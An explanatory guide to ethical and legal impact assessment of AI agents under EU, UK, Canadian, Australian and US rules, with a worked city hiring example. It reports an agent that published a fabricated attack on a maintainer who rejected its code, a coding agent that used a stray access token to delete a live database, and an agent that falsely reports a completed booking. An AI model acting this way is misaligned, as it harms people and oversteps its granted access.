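# Ethical Risk and Impact Assessment for AI Agents: Bias, Transparency and Accountability

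## What is an impact assessment, and what changes when the system is an agent?

An impact assessment is a documented study of a system's likely effects on people and the measures that will prevent or repair harm. An organisation carries it out before putting the system to use and updates it afterwards. The method began in environmental planning and spread to privacy. Since 2019, governments and standards bodies have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to systems that do one job, such as scoring a loan application, ranking a CV or flagging a tax return. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions through other software, and some of those actions affect people who never agreed to deal with the agent.

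Scott Shambaugh is one such person. He volunteers as a maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project wants a human behind every contribution and had set this task aside for beginners. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a computer by itself. As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that week, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written against Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the post of about 1,100 words contained obvious fabrications. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then had to withdraw an article about the affair because it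 contained quotations from him that an AI tool had invented.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, then mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering the post or reading it before it was published, and they left the agent running for six days afterwards. Nobody outside has the agent's full activity logs, and the operator has an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The harm to him is the same in each case, but the precaution that would have helped is different. A human check before publication would have stopped an unsupervised agent, but not an operator who wanted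 the post.

### Agents, tools and trajectories

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains this as a deliberate choice, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture and so already covers agents. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an agent in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. The OECD's definition, set out in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, adds that agents act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools and adapt to changing inputs.

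"Agentic AI" has a less settled meaning. The OECD generally uses it for several coordinated agents that work over long periods with little supervision. CIPL's *Agentic AI* (2025), from a think tank with industry funding, uses it the same way. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, uses it for any language model that developers have connected to tools, so two documents about "agentic AI" may describe quite different systems.

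A tool is any program, database, account or service that an agent can call to read or change something. The ability to change things matters most for an assessment. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) distinguishes agents from conversational assistants by their power to change other systems, because errors then spread into records and later decisions. A fact invented by a chatbot misleads whoever is reading, but an agent can write the same error into a customer's file, where the next clerk or program treats it as true.

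The tools also determine much of the harm a given model can do. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had a GitHub account and its own website; without the website, it could have complained only in a comment thread. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with its harness, the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. A safety report on the model alone therefore leaves much of the agent unexamined.

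*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* puts the mechanism in two lines of notation. At step *t* the agent receives an observation oₜ, holds a memory mₜ, and produces an action:

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ; θ)

mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here θ is the underlying language model, π is the rule that turns observation and memory into an action, and μ is the rule that updates the memory. An action can be a tool call, a message to a person or another agent, or a piece of text. Changing the model may change the agent's behaviour even if every instruction stays the same. Because memory carries over, the same request can also produce different actions on different days. OpenClaw agents keep part of their memory in a file that describes their personality, and they can edit that file themselves. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh does not know when the line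 "Don't stand down" got into its file.

The trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's steps in one task: inputs, intermediate text, tool calls and results. Anthropic uses "transcript" and "trace" for the same thing, and OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines a trace almost identically. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. For example, a booking agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. An assessor needs records of both the trajectory and the outcome, and probably a third record of what happened to the person affected, which often appears in neither.

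### Risk, impact, and whether to do it at all

Risk assessment, impact assessment and ethics review are different exercises, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A hiring agent shows how they differ. The ICO describes early agents that could write the job description, filter the applicants, hold a first interview by chatbot, book further interviews and send feedback.

A risk assessment identifies what can go wrong and estimates how often each failure will happen and how much harm it would do. The agent might send a rejection to the wrong candidate, leak a CV, or follow an instruction hidden in an application. Companies tend to consider harm to themselves first.

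An impact assessment starts by listing who is affected and how. For a hiring agent, this includes the applicants, the referees whose details appear in the CVs, and the recruiters whose work changes. Some effects involve no malfunction, so they would not appear in a register of failures. For example, an agent that runs exactly as designed can still shut out a good candidate who cannot cope with a chatbot interview.

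Ethics review is about whether a project should go ahead at all. An employer may find that using an agent to reject job applicants has small risks and manageable impacts, and still conclude that a person should do it. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) proposes a narrower check for engineers, an "Agency Justification Record", in which a team must explain why something simpler would not do before it commits to building an agent. However strong the rest of the case, an agent is ruled out if a fixed workflow already does the job well enough, if nobody can verify the outcomes, or if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. An agent that publishes accusations about a named person would probably fail on the last ground. The record covers only part of what an ethics review should, because it is only about whether a task needs an agent, and a well-justified agent can still serve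 a bad purpose.

In practice the three overlap. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) uses the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which Article 27 of the AI Act requires of certain organisations, as a model with four parts: identify the affected groups, describe foreseeable impacts, specify oversight and mitigation, and reconsider deployment if the risks cannot be adequately controlled. The last part is an ethics question within an impact assessment. This kind of overlap is harmless, but it is a serious mistake to believe that a completed risk register covers impact when nobody has yet written down who is affected.

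### Where the method comes from

The United States Congress created the model for impact assessments in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Before a major project, a federal agency had to write a detailed statement of its environmental effects and of the alternatives. The Supreme Court later held that this duty is procedural, so the agency must look hard at the consequences but need not choose the least harmful option. Many later kinds of impact assessment have the same limit.

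Privacy regulators in Canada, New Zealand and Australia took up the idea in the 1990s. In 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made one form of it, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), compulsory for high-risk uses of personal data. A parallel approach developed in human rights. Under the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should identify their effects on people, consult those people, and rank harms by severity to the victim. This ranking is the human rights tradition's main addition, since an ordinary corporate risk register ranks risks by cost to the firm.

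Canada's federal government was early in building an impact assessment for automated decisions. Its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, part of a 2019 directive, is a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels, with stricter safeguards at each level up. International guidance followed in May 2025 with *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005:2025). It is for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI, and it covers when to assess, who is responsible, how to record the results and how to monitor afterwards. The documentation has separate headings for intended uses, unintended uses, reasonably foreseeable misuse and the parties whom the system directly affects. Annexes link the assessment to risk management and to other assessments. The standard is guidance and does not settle whether any law requires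 an agent to be assessed.

The Canadian questionnaire suits a department that wants to automate decisions on a permit or a benefit. An official can state at the start the system's purpose, its input data, the decision it produces and the department responsible for it, but with an agent, each of those four statements can turn out to be false.

### Four assumptions that agents break

Assessors begin by writing down the system's purpose. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had a legitimate one, which was to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. An assessment based on that purpose would have listed faulty code, security holes and wasted reviewer time, but probably not an attack on a reviewer's character. *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy paper that draws on a consultation of 30 companies, describes how an agent can gradually drift from what the user meant over a long task, as it reinterprets its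 instructions and generates intermediate objectives.

One answer is to assess several purposes. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes that the assessor of a general-purpose system define several deployment scenarios. A model that drafts legal texts, for example, might serve judges in one and legislators in another. For each scenario, the assessor sets out the facts, the obligations and the fundamental rights in play, and marks whether the scenario promotes each right, demotes it or has an undefined effect on it. This improves on a single line about purpose, but someone still has to think of the scenarios beforehand, and an agent with broad tools can create new ones as it works.

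An agent's inputs are also hard to fix in advance. A credit-scoring model takes a set list of fields, but the ICO observes that agents can work with unstructured material that people created for other purposes. In April 2026, a coding agent working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its login credentials. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the cloud storage that held the live database. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that three months of customer data disappeared in nine seconds. The founder blamed the makers of the agent and of the model, while many people online thought the founder was at fault. Whoever was responsible, an inventory of the data meant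 for the test environment would have missed the access token.

Older forms of assessment also look for the decision, the moment when the system grants or refuses something. That moment is hard to find in the hiring agent. The wording of the advertisement influences who applies, the filter removes most of them, the chatbot's questions favour some of the rest, and the choice of interview slots excludes a few more. An applicant can therefore be rejected without any single step looking like a refusal. Anthropic warns that mistakes can propagate and compound over many steps. It also notes that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). An assessment should therefore cover the range of trajectories the agent could take, since any one test run is only a sample of them.

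Impact assessments also assume that one organisation is in charge of the system. Shambaugh's attacker ran on models from several companies, and its operator switched between them so that no company could see everything it was doing. Ordinary deployments have a milder form of this problem. *Agentic AI* points to silent updates of upstream models, which can invalidate earlier explanations of how a system behaves. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* sensibly recommends updating an assessment after any material change in model, provider or context, but an organisation can't do this if it doesn't know about the change.

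How far the assumptions fail depends on the agent. The older software agents that the ICO mentions, such as automatic stock ordering within preset limits, fit the traditional form, and so would a modern agent with a fixed workflow and a few read-only tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* holds that the existing legal framework already addresses the added risks in principle, though they need separate analysis in practice. That seems right for more limited deployments, which may well be the majority, since the companies behind *Agentic AI* mostly used agents for technical and support work where human oversight remains central. It is less reassuring for an agent with open web access, a writable memory and an owner who does not want it to check in.

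### The parties

Five parties recur whenever an agent harms someone. The hiring agent again serves as the example.

| Party | What it does | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying language model | An AI company that has never seen the job advertisement |
| Agent provider | Connects the model to tools and supplies the result under its own name | A recruitment software firm |
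| Deployer | Uses the agent under its own authority | The employer |
| User | Gives the agent its tasks | A recruiter on the employer's staff |
| Affected person | Bears the effects, whether or not they use the agent | An applicant, or an applicant's referee |

One organisation or person can hold several of these roles. An employer that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer, and a hobbyist who runs an agent at home is both deployer and user in the everyday sense.

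European law sorts these parties with two pairs of terms. Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system under its own authority. Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Because the first pair concerns a product and the second concerns data, the roles do not always correspond. In the simple version of the hiring example, the employer is deployer and controller, and the software firm is provider and processor. If the firm then reuses the recorded interviews to improve its product, it becomes a controller for that use because the purpose is its own, but its role under the AI Act does not change.

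Agents make this sorting harder because they can send data to an outside service that nobody listed at the start. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Spanish guidance, reports that an agent's autonomy makes it harder to allocate responsibilities and that the controller and processor roles need specific analysis. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) adds that putting an agent into an existing process will often be a real change in the data processing, so an organisation cannot simply rely on its existing DPIA.

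Shambaugh had no contract with any of these parties. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. Here there was a person, the operator, but they stayed anonymous even after coming forward. The AI Act might not have applied to the operator even if they had been named. Its definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity, and the operator called the project a social experiment.

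## Which laws and standards require an agent to be assessed?

Whether an organisation must assess an AI agent depends on what the agent is for, whose data it handles and what kind of organisation uses it, because the main laws on impact assessment do not single out agents. In the EU, a city council that uses a hiring agent will need a fundamental rights assessment, while a supermarket chain using the same software will not, although it will probably need a data protection assessment.

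### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. This applies to systems intended for a use listed in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, including employment, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration.

The opening of *Article 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to public bodies and private entities that provide public services, whichever Annex III system they use, except those for critical infrastructure such as water or electricity supply. It also applies to any deployer, public or private, that uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The Act's preamble gives healthcare, education, social services and housing as examples of public services.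 On a literal reading, a private clinic would therefore have to carry out a FRIA for its hiring agent, because the duty depends on the kind of organisation, not on whether hiring is itself a public service.

Article 27 does not require an ordinary private employer to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) about its applicants. Its hiring agent is still high-risk, so the provider must run a risk management process that covers fundamental rights, and the employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer confederation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. National law could fill part of the gap. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets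 a minimum for public bodies, so member states may demand a stricter review before deployment.

A FRIA has six elements:

- the deployer's processes in which it will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- how the deployer will carry out human oversight;
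- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain.

A bank with a credit-scoring model can answer the first three questions from its own procedures. They are harder for a benefits office whose agent may decide, halfway through a case, to email the applicant's landlord or former employer. The landlord is then an affected person, but the office will have listed landlords only if someone considered what the agent could do with its email account.

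In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment the provider has done. The deployer must update the FRIA when it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed, so it judges for itself whether an update is needed.

The deployer then sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks compliance with the Act. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, deployers may be exempt from this notice where an authority has let a system onto the market under the Act's emergency procedure. Under the same article, a FRIA complements a DPIA that already meets some of the same obligations, so nobody has to write the same analysis twice. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form, uses one description of the project and the AI system for both assessments, followed by separate questions on whether each is necessary.

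None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the AI Act, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, and deployers must comply with Article 27 from the same day.

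On 16 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft of the form that deployers will have to use for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes the form as a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1). The AI Office, the Commission department responsible for the Act, wrote the questionnaire with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. An accompanying draft notice explains which deployers must do a FRIA, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the provider's. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. The Commission will then finalise the template, make its use compulsory and put an automated version online.

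The AI Office has also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft form on one of their own systems. If too many volunteer, it will balance them by area and type of use, size and type of deployer, and member state. It does not mention system design as a criterion, so whether anyone tests the form on an agent may depend on who volunteers.

### Classifying a system with no single purpose

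The EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) only for high-risk systems. It classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An agent sold for screening job applicants is easy to classify this way. It is harder to classify an agent that is sold for "office administration" but will also screen applicants if a user gives it their CVs.

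The most detailed official answer is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, in particular where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, and the system is then high-risk. Exclusions must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, so excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the provider's advertising promotes it.

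The draft guidelines interpret "intended" broadly. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and uses a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses outside that purpose. The draft repeats this distinction but also uses foreseeability to help determine what the provider intended. Read literally, it would make almost every general-purpose agent high-risk unless its provider had carefully ruled out the uses in Annex III. The practical argument for this reading is that a provider could otherwise sell subscriptions to recruiters while disclaiming recruitment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

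A provider can also take a listed system out of the high-risk class. Article 6(3) allows this if the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

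A provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption, and meeting one condition is enough. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement but reduced the information that providers must submit. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work.

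Several of the hiring agent's tasks would qualify for the exemption if separate programs did them. The European Commission's examples are a program that books interviews, one that acknowledges applications by email, and one that drafts a job description from duties and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen. The drafting program loses the exemption if it chooses the qualifications itself. Software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers is high-risk, as is software that ranks CVs, even if recruiters can override the ranking.

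An agent may do all of these in a single trajectory. The draft therefore assesses components together when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it explicitly includes "agentic AI systems". The interview scheduler inside a hiring agent is thus high-risk, as are the agent's other components. In comments published by Pinsent Masons, a lawyer named Horion welcomed this approach for preventing attempts to avoid the rules by artificially dividing a system into pieces.

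The draft's two passages on agentic systems are not quite consistent. The first treats linked components as high-risk if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. The second denies the Article 6(3) exemption to a component of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that condition, and refers back to a paragraph on a different subject. Read literally, the second passage would make even a harmless file converter high-risk if an agent called it. This breadth is probably a drafting error, since the draft also excludes from the high-risk category separable functions that contribute nothing to a high-risk purpose.

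Providers cannot avoid high-risk classification by adding a person to approve the results. The European Commission says that human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the high-risk list, and matters under Article 6(3) only as evidence that the system's task is minor. Who controls the agent can matter more. A tool that a jobseeker uses to find vacancies or improve a CV is outside the employment category because the candidate runs it, not the employer. But a consumer platform's tool for ranking self-employed service providers is high-risk because the ranking affects their livelihoods. A personal assistant promoted as a way to find a cleaner or a tutor might come close to that example.

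The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh and the one that deleted PocketOS's database would very likely not have been classified as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because they were writing and fixing software, which is not an Annex III use. Annex III lists systems by their intended use, but the damage in both cases came from what the agent could access.

More official guidance on agents may follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Act Advisory Forum, a group of outside experts and interested parties, discussed agents on 16 November as one possible subject for its work.

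### When a deployer becomes the provider

If a provider clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials and an employer uses the agent for recruitment anyway, the employer may legally become the provider under Article 25. A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The European Commission confirms that the rule on changed purpose also covers general-purpose systems.

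The employer would then need to set up risk management, write technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and register the system. Normally the original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information, but Article 25 releases a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use. The same exclusion makes the employer responsible, so the employer would have to meet these requirements without a right to the documentation it needs.

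It is unclear what counts as changing an agent's purpose. A company surely does so if it writes recruitment instructions for a general agent and connects it to its applicant database, but a recruiter who once pastes three CVs into the same agent perhaps does not. The question is harder still when someone asks an agent to solve a staffing problem and it starts ranking applicants without being told to, because no person chose the new purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be the natural place to clarify this.

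A private employer that becomes a provider this way still does not have to carry out a FRIA. The employer must consider fundamental rights in its risk management, but it does not have to send the authority a completed questionnaire about its own use of the agent.

According to the European Commission, high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The draft sets the cut-off at 2 August 2026, the original start date of the rules, but it may have moved with the postponement. It seems unclear whether replacing an agent's underlying model counts as a significant design change, and many agents will go through several models before 2030.

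Supervision is also divided between the AI Office and national authorities. When the same company or group develops both an agent and its model, the European Parliament and Council give the AI Office exclusive power to supervise the agent, with some exceptions. National authorities still supervise deployers outside that company or group. A local council that buys such an agent would therefore notify a national authority of its FRIA, while the AI Office supervises the company that built the agent.

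### The data protection impact assessment

For most private companies in the EU, the older duty in Article 35 of the GDPR matters sooner. A controller must complete a DPIA before it starts processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people, particularly if it uses new technology. The article gives three examples:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, leading to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
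- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records, or of criminal records;
- large-scale monitoring of public places.

EU data protection authorities list nine warning signs and advise that processing with any two of them will usually require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The signs are scoring or evaluating people, automated decisions with significant effects, systematic monitoring, sensitive data, large-scale processing, combining datasets, data about vulnerable people, innovative technology, and processing that can keep someone from a right, service or contract.

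A hiring agent meets at least three of these criteria, because it scores people, affects their access to work and uses new technology. Private employers are not exempt. An agent that only arranges one manager's meetings is a less clear case. If it can also read the manager's mailbox and the customer database, it meets two criteria, because it combines datasets and uses new technology. Many office agents would probably reach the threshold this way without making decisions about anyone. The new technology criterion will be harder to apply as agents become common, but the others do not depend on novelty.

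The DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. If the risk remains high after those measures, the controller must consult the regulator before processing begins. The controller must also review the DPIA when the risk changes, for example because it has added an agent to an existing process.

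The trigger fits agents better than Annex III does because it depends on the data and the effects on people, so a coding agent with access to customer records can meet it. But it still relies on a forecast, and would probably have missed the attack on Shambaugh, since the agent gathered its material about him only after he rejected its work.

The UK kept the same DPIA duty after leaving the EU. In January 2026 its data protection regulator, the ICO, published a report on agentic AI. The report sets out the ICO's early thoughts on the technology and its risks, with four scenarios for the next two to five years. It is not formal guidance on when an agent needs a DPIA. Its main legal point is that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems.

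Several of the risks that the ICO lists match the warning signs for a DPIA. Agents may increase the number of automated decisions, and they may use or infer sensitive data that nobody meant them to have. Other risks concern matters that a DPIA must examine. Organisations may set purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks, and agents may process more personal data than the task needs. The ICO also shares the Spanish regulator's concern about telling controllers from processors.

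The ICO found that an agent's design, especially which data and tools it can reach, affects how data protection law applies to it. Its three examples of poor implementation are an agent with no clear purpose, one with access to databases it does not need, and one that nobody can properly secure, monitor or stop. An assessor could turn these into questions and answer them from the agent's settings before it handles any cases. The ICO planned to consult during 2026 on updated guidance about automated decisions, which may clarify when agents come under the rules.

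### Standards

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/IEC 42001, a companion to the ISO/IEC 42005 guidance, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including a process for assessing impacts on people and society. An organisation needs this process to be certified, so a customer that requires certification indirectly requires impact assessments. However, the certificate covers the organisation's management system and is not evidence that a given agent is safe.

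The EU's own standards will carry more legal weight. A provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament notes that one standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development. The draft standard on risk management covers risks to fundamental rights as well as health and safety, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). This standard will matter particularly to private employers, because the provider's risk management is the main place where the AI Act requires anyone to consider their applicants' rights.

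Singapore published a governance framework written specifically for agents in January 2026, but it is voluntary.

### Duties outside Europe

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments. Before a department starts using a system that makes an administrative decision or assists the official who makes it, the department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. It must update them when the system's functions or scope change. An agent that only collects documents and summarises a case for an official can be covered, because it assists with the decision. The Directive does not cover an agent that helps a department choose office furniture, regardless of what else the agent can access.

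Australia's federal government took a broader approach in version 2.0 of its policy on the responsible use of AI in government. Agencies must begin assessing the impact of AI uses that fall within the policy by 15 December 2026. The Digital Transformation Agency supplies a tool for this, which starts with screening questions and continues to a full assessment if the risks are not low. The policy covers some systems that deal directly with the public without a person checking the output, as well as uses that involve formal decisions. Agencies assess each use case, which suits agents reasonably well, provided the agency notices when staff have found a new use for an agent it has already assessed.

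Rules from California's privacy regulator, in force since 1 January 2026, apply to private companies that exceed certain thresholds, such as one for annual revenue. A company must assess the risks before it uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision about a person, which includes decisions on employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare. Other activities that require an assessment include selling personal data and processing sensitive data. The company must weigh the benefits of the processing against its negative effects and record the safeguards. It must review the assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. For activities that began before 2026 and continue, the company must complete the assessment by 31 December 2027.

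A private employer in California may therefore have to assess a hiring agent when a similar employer in the EU does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). But California counts a system as automated decision-making only if it replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement. The system can fall outside that category if a recruiter understands the agent's output, considers other relevant information and has authority to overrule it. Under the European draft guidelines, this human review would not affect whether hiring is a listed use. California's test is harder to apply to an agent because a person may carefully review the final shortlist without seeing the applicants the agent had already removed.

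Colorado's position is less certain. Its 2024 AI statute, SB 24-205, came closest to the European model because it would have required deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 it appears to have replaced the statute with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 and relies on notices, explanations and human review of adverse decisions. If so, Colorado no longer has a general duty to write impact assessments for AI. Anyone operating there should check the enacted text, as older summaries may be out of date.

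| Duty | Trigger | Who must do it | Content | Date | Fit with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: FRIA, AI Act Article 27 | First use of an Annex III high-risk system, except critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers in credit scoring or life and health insurance | Process, period and frequency of use, people affected, risks, oversight, response and complaints | From 2 December 2027 | Weak for general-purpose agents, because it depends on intended purpose; most private employers are outside |
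| EU and UK: DPIA, Article 35 of the GDPR and UK GDPR | Processing of personal data likely to create a high risk | Controller | Description, necessity and proportionality, risks, measures | In force since May 2018 | Fairly good; catches many agents with broad data access, but relies on foreseeing what they will do |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | System makes or assists an administrative decision | Federal departments | Questionnaire leading to one of four impact levels, with published results | In force; departments have had to comply since April 2020 | Good for casework agents; misses agents that do other work |
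| Australia: government AI policy | AI use case within the policy's scope | Federal agencies | Screening questions, then a full assessment if risks are not low | By 15 December 2026 | Fairly good, if agencies notice new uses |
| California: privacy risk assessment | Automated technology for a significant decision, and other risky processing | Businesses above the legal thresholds | Purpose, benefits, negative effects, safeguards | Since 1 January 2026; existing activities by 31 December 2027 | Covers private hiring, but meaningful human review can remove the automated-decision trigger |
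| Colorado: SB 24-205 | High-risk system in a consequential decision | Deployers | Purpose, data, discrimination risks, safeguards, monitoring | Postponed to 30 June 2026, then apparently replaced before it applied | Probably no current assessment duty |

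## How is an agent assessed, step by step?

A hypothetical city government in the EU fills a few hundred posts a year, from bus mechanics to town planners. It wants an AI agent to search for candidates, screen applications, write to applicants and book interviews. A software firm will supply the agent, so the firm is the provider and the city is the deployer. The city will need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from 2 December 2027, and a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the agent handles its first application.

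The law lists what these assessments must contain but largely leaves the order of work to the assessor, and two guides help with this. The first, ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, is training material from a European civil society organisation. It describes a five-phase process for any high-risk system: planning, assessing and reducing the impacts, deciding whether to deploy, monitoring, and consulting affected people throughout.

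The other guide is Singapore's voluntary framework for agents. The government launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records, and published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed the framework. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four dimensions:

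- assess the risks and bound them before deployment, by choosing suitable uses and restricting what the agent can do;
- make people meaningfully accountable, by dividing up responsibilities and deciding where a person must approve an action;
- use technical controls, testing and monitoring throughout the agent's life;
- give users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly.

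The Singapore framework is more useful than the European guide on tools and permissions, but it has much less on people who neither use the agent nor work for the organisation.

### Describe the tasks

"AI-assisted recruitment" is too vague to assess, so each of the city's four tasks needs its own entry listing what starts the task, what the agent may decide alone and who acts on the result. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (its freedom to choose its own steps). An agent can have little autonomy but a large action-space, for example if it books interviews by a fixed procedure but has full access to a recruiter's email account.

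Screening needs the most detail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a risk template for recording where a model's output becomes a decision, where the decision becomes an action, and who adopts each. Suppose the agent scores every application out of 100 and the software automatically rejects anything below 60. The agent produces the scores, but whoever set the cutoff at 60 made a decision about hundreds of people in advance. The template requires evidence for each entry, so the city should check the software's settings instead of relying on the provider's description.

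The assessor should also write down what the city could use instead of the agent. According to ECNL, a strong FRIA considers less intrusive options, including no AI, and explains the choice. For example, an ordinary calendar program can offer interview slots, and a form can check whether a bus driver has the right licence. These comparisons are easiest to make before the city signs a contract.

### List everything the agent can reach

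In *The FRIA is coming*, an October 2026 article for privacy professionals, Kumar reports that in conversations, governance teams can usually name the model, the vendor and the intended use. They are much less certain what the system can access once someone connects it to the organisation's own systems. Kumar therefore argues for assessing connectors, the links through which an AI system reaches email, files and databases. Even an ordinary model can expose a great deal if it has broad access, because access determines which documents a model can retrieve, however capable it is.

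For the city, the inventory might look like this:

| Tool | What the task needs | What the account allows |
|---|---|---|
| Applications database | Read applications for the current vacancy | Read, edit and delete all applications from the past six years |
| Email | Read applicants' replies and send standard messages | Read and send from every mailbox in the personnel department |
| Staff calendars | See when interviewers are free | Read the title and notes of every appointment |
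| Personnel files | Read job descriptions | Read sickness, pay and grievance records |
| Professional networking site | Find people with certain skills | Search all profiles and message any member |

The difference between the last two columns matters most. If a city bus driver applies to be depot manager, the agent could find the driver's sickness record while looking for the job description. It might then use the record in its screening, although nobody asked it to. An assessment based only on the intended task would miss this risk, as it would have missed the access token at PocketOS.

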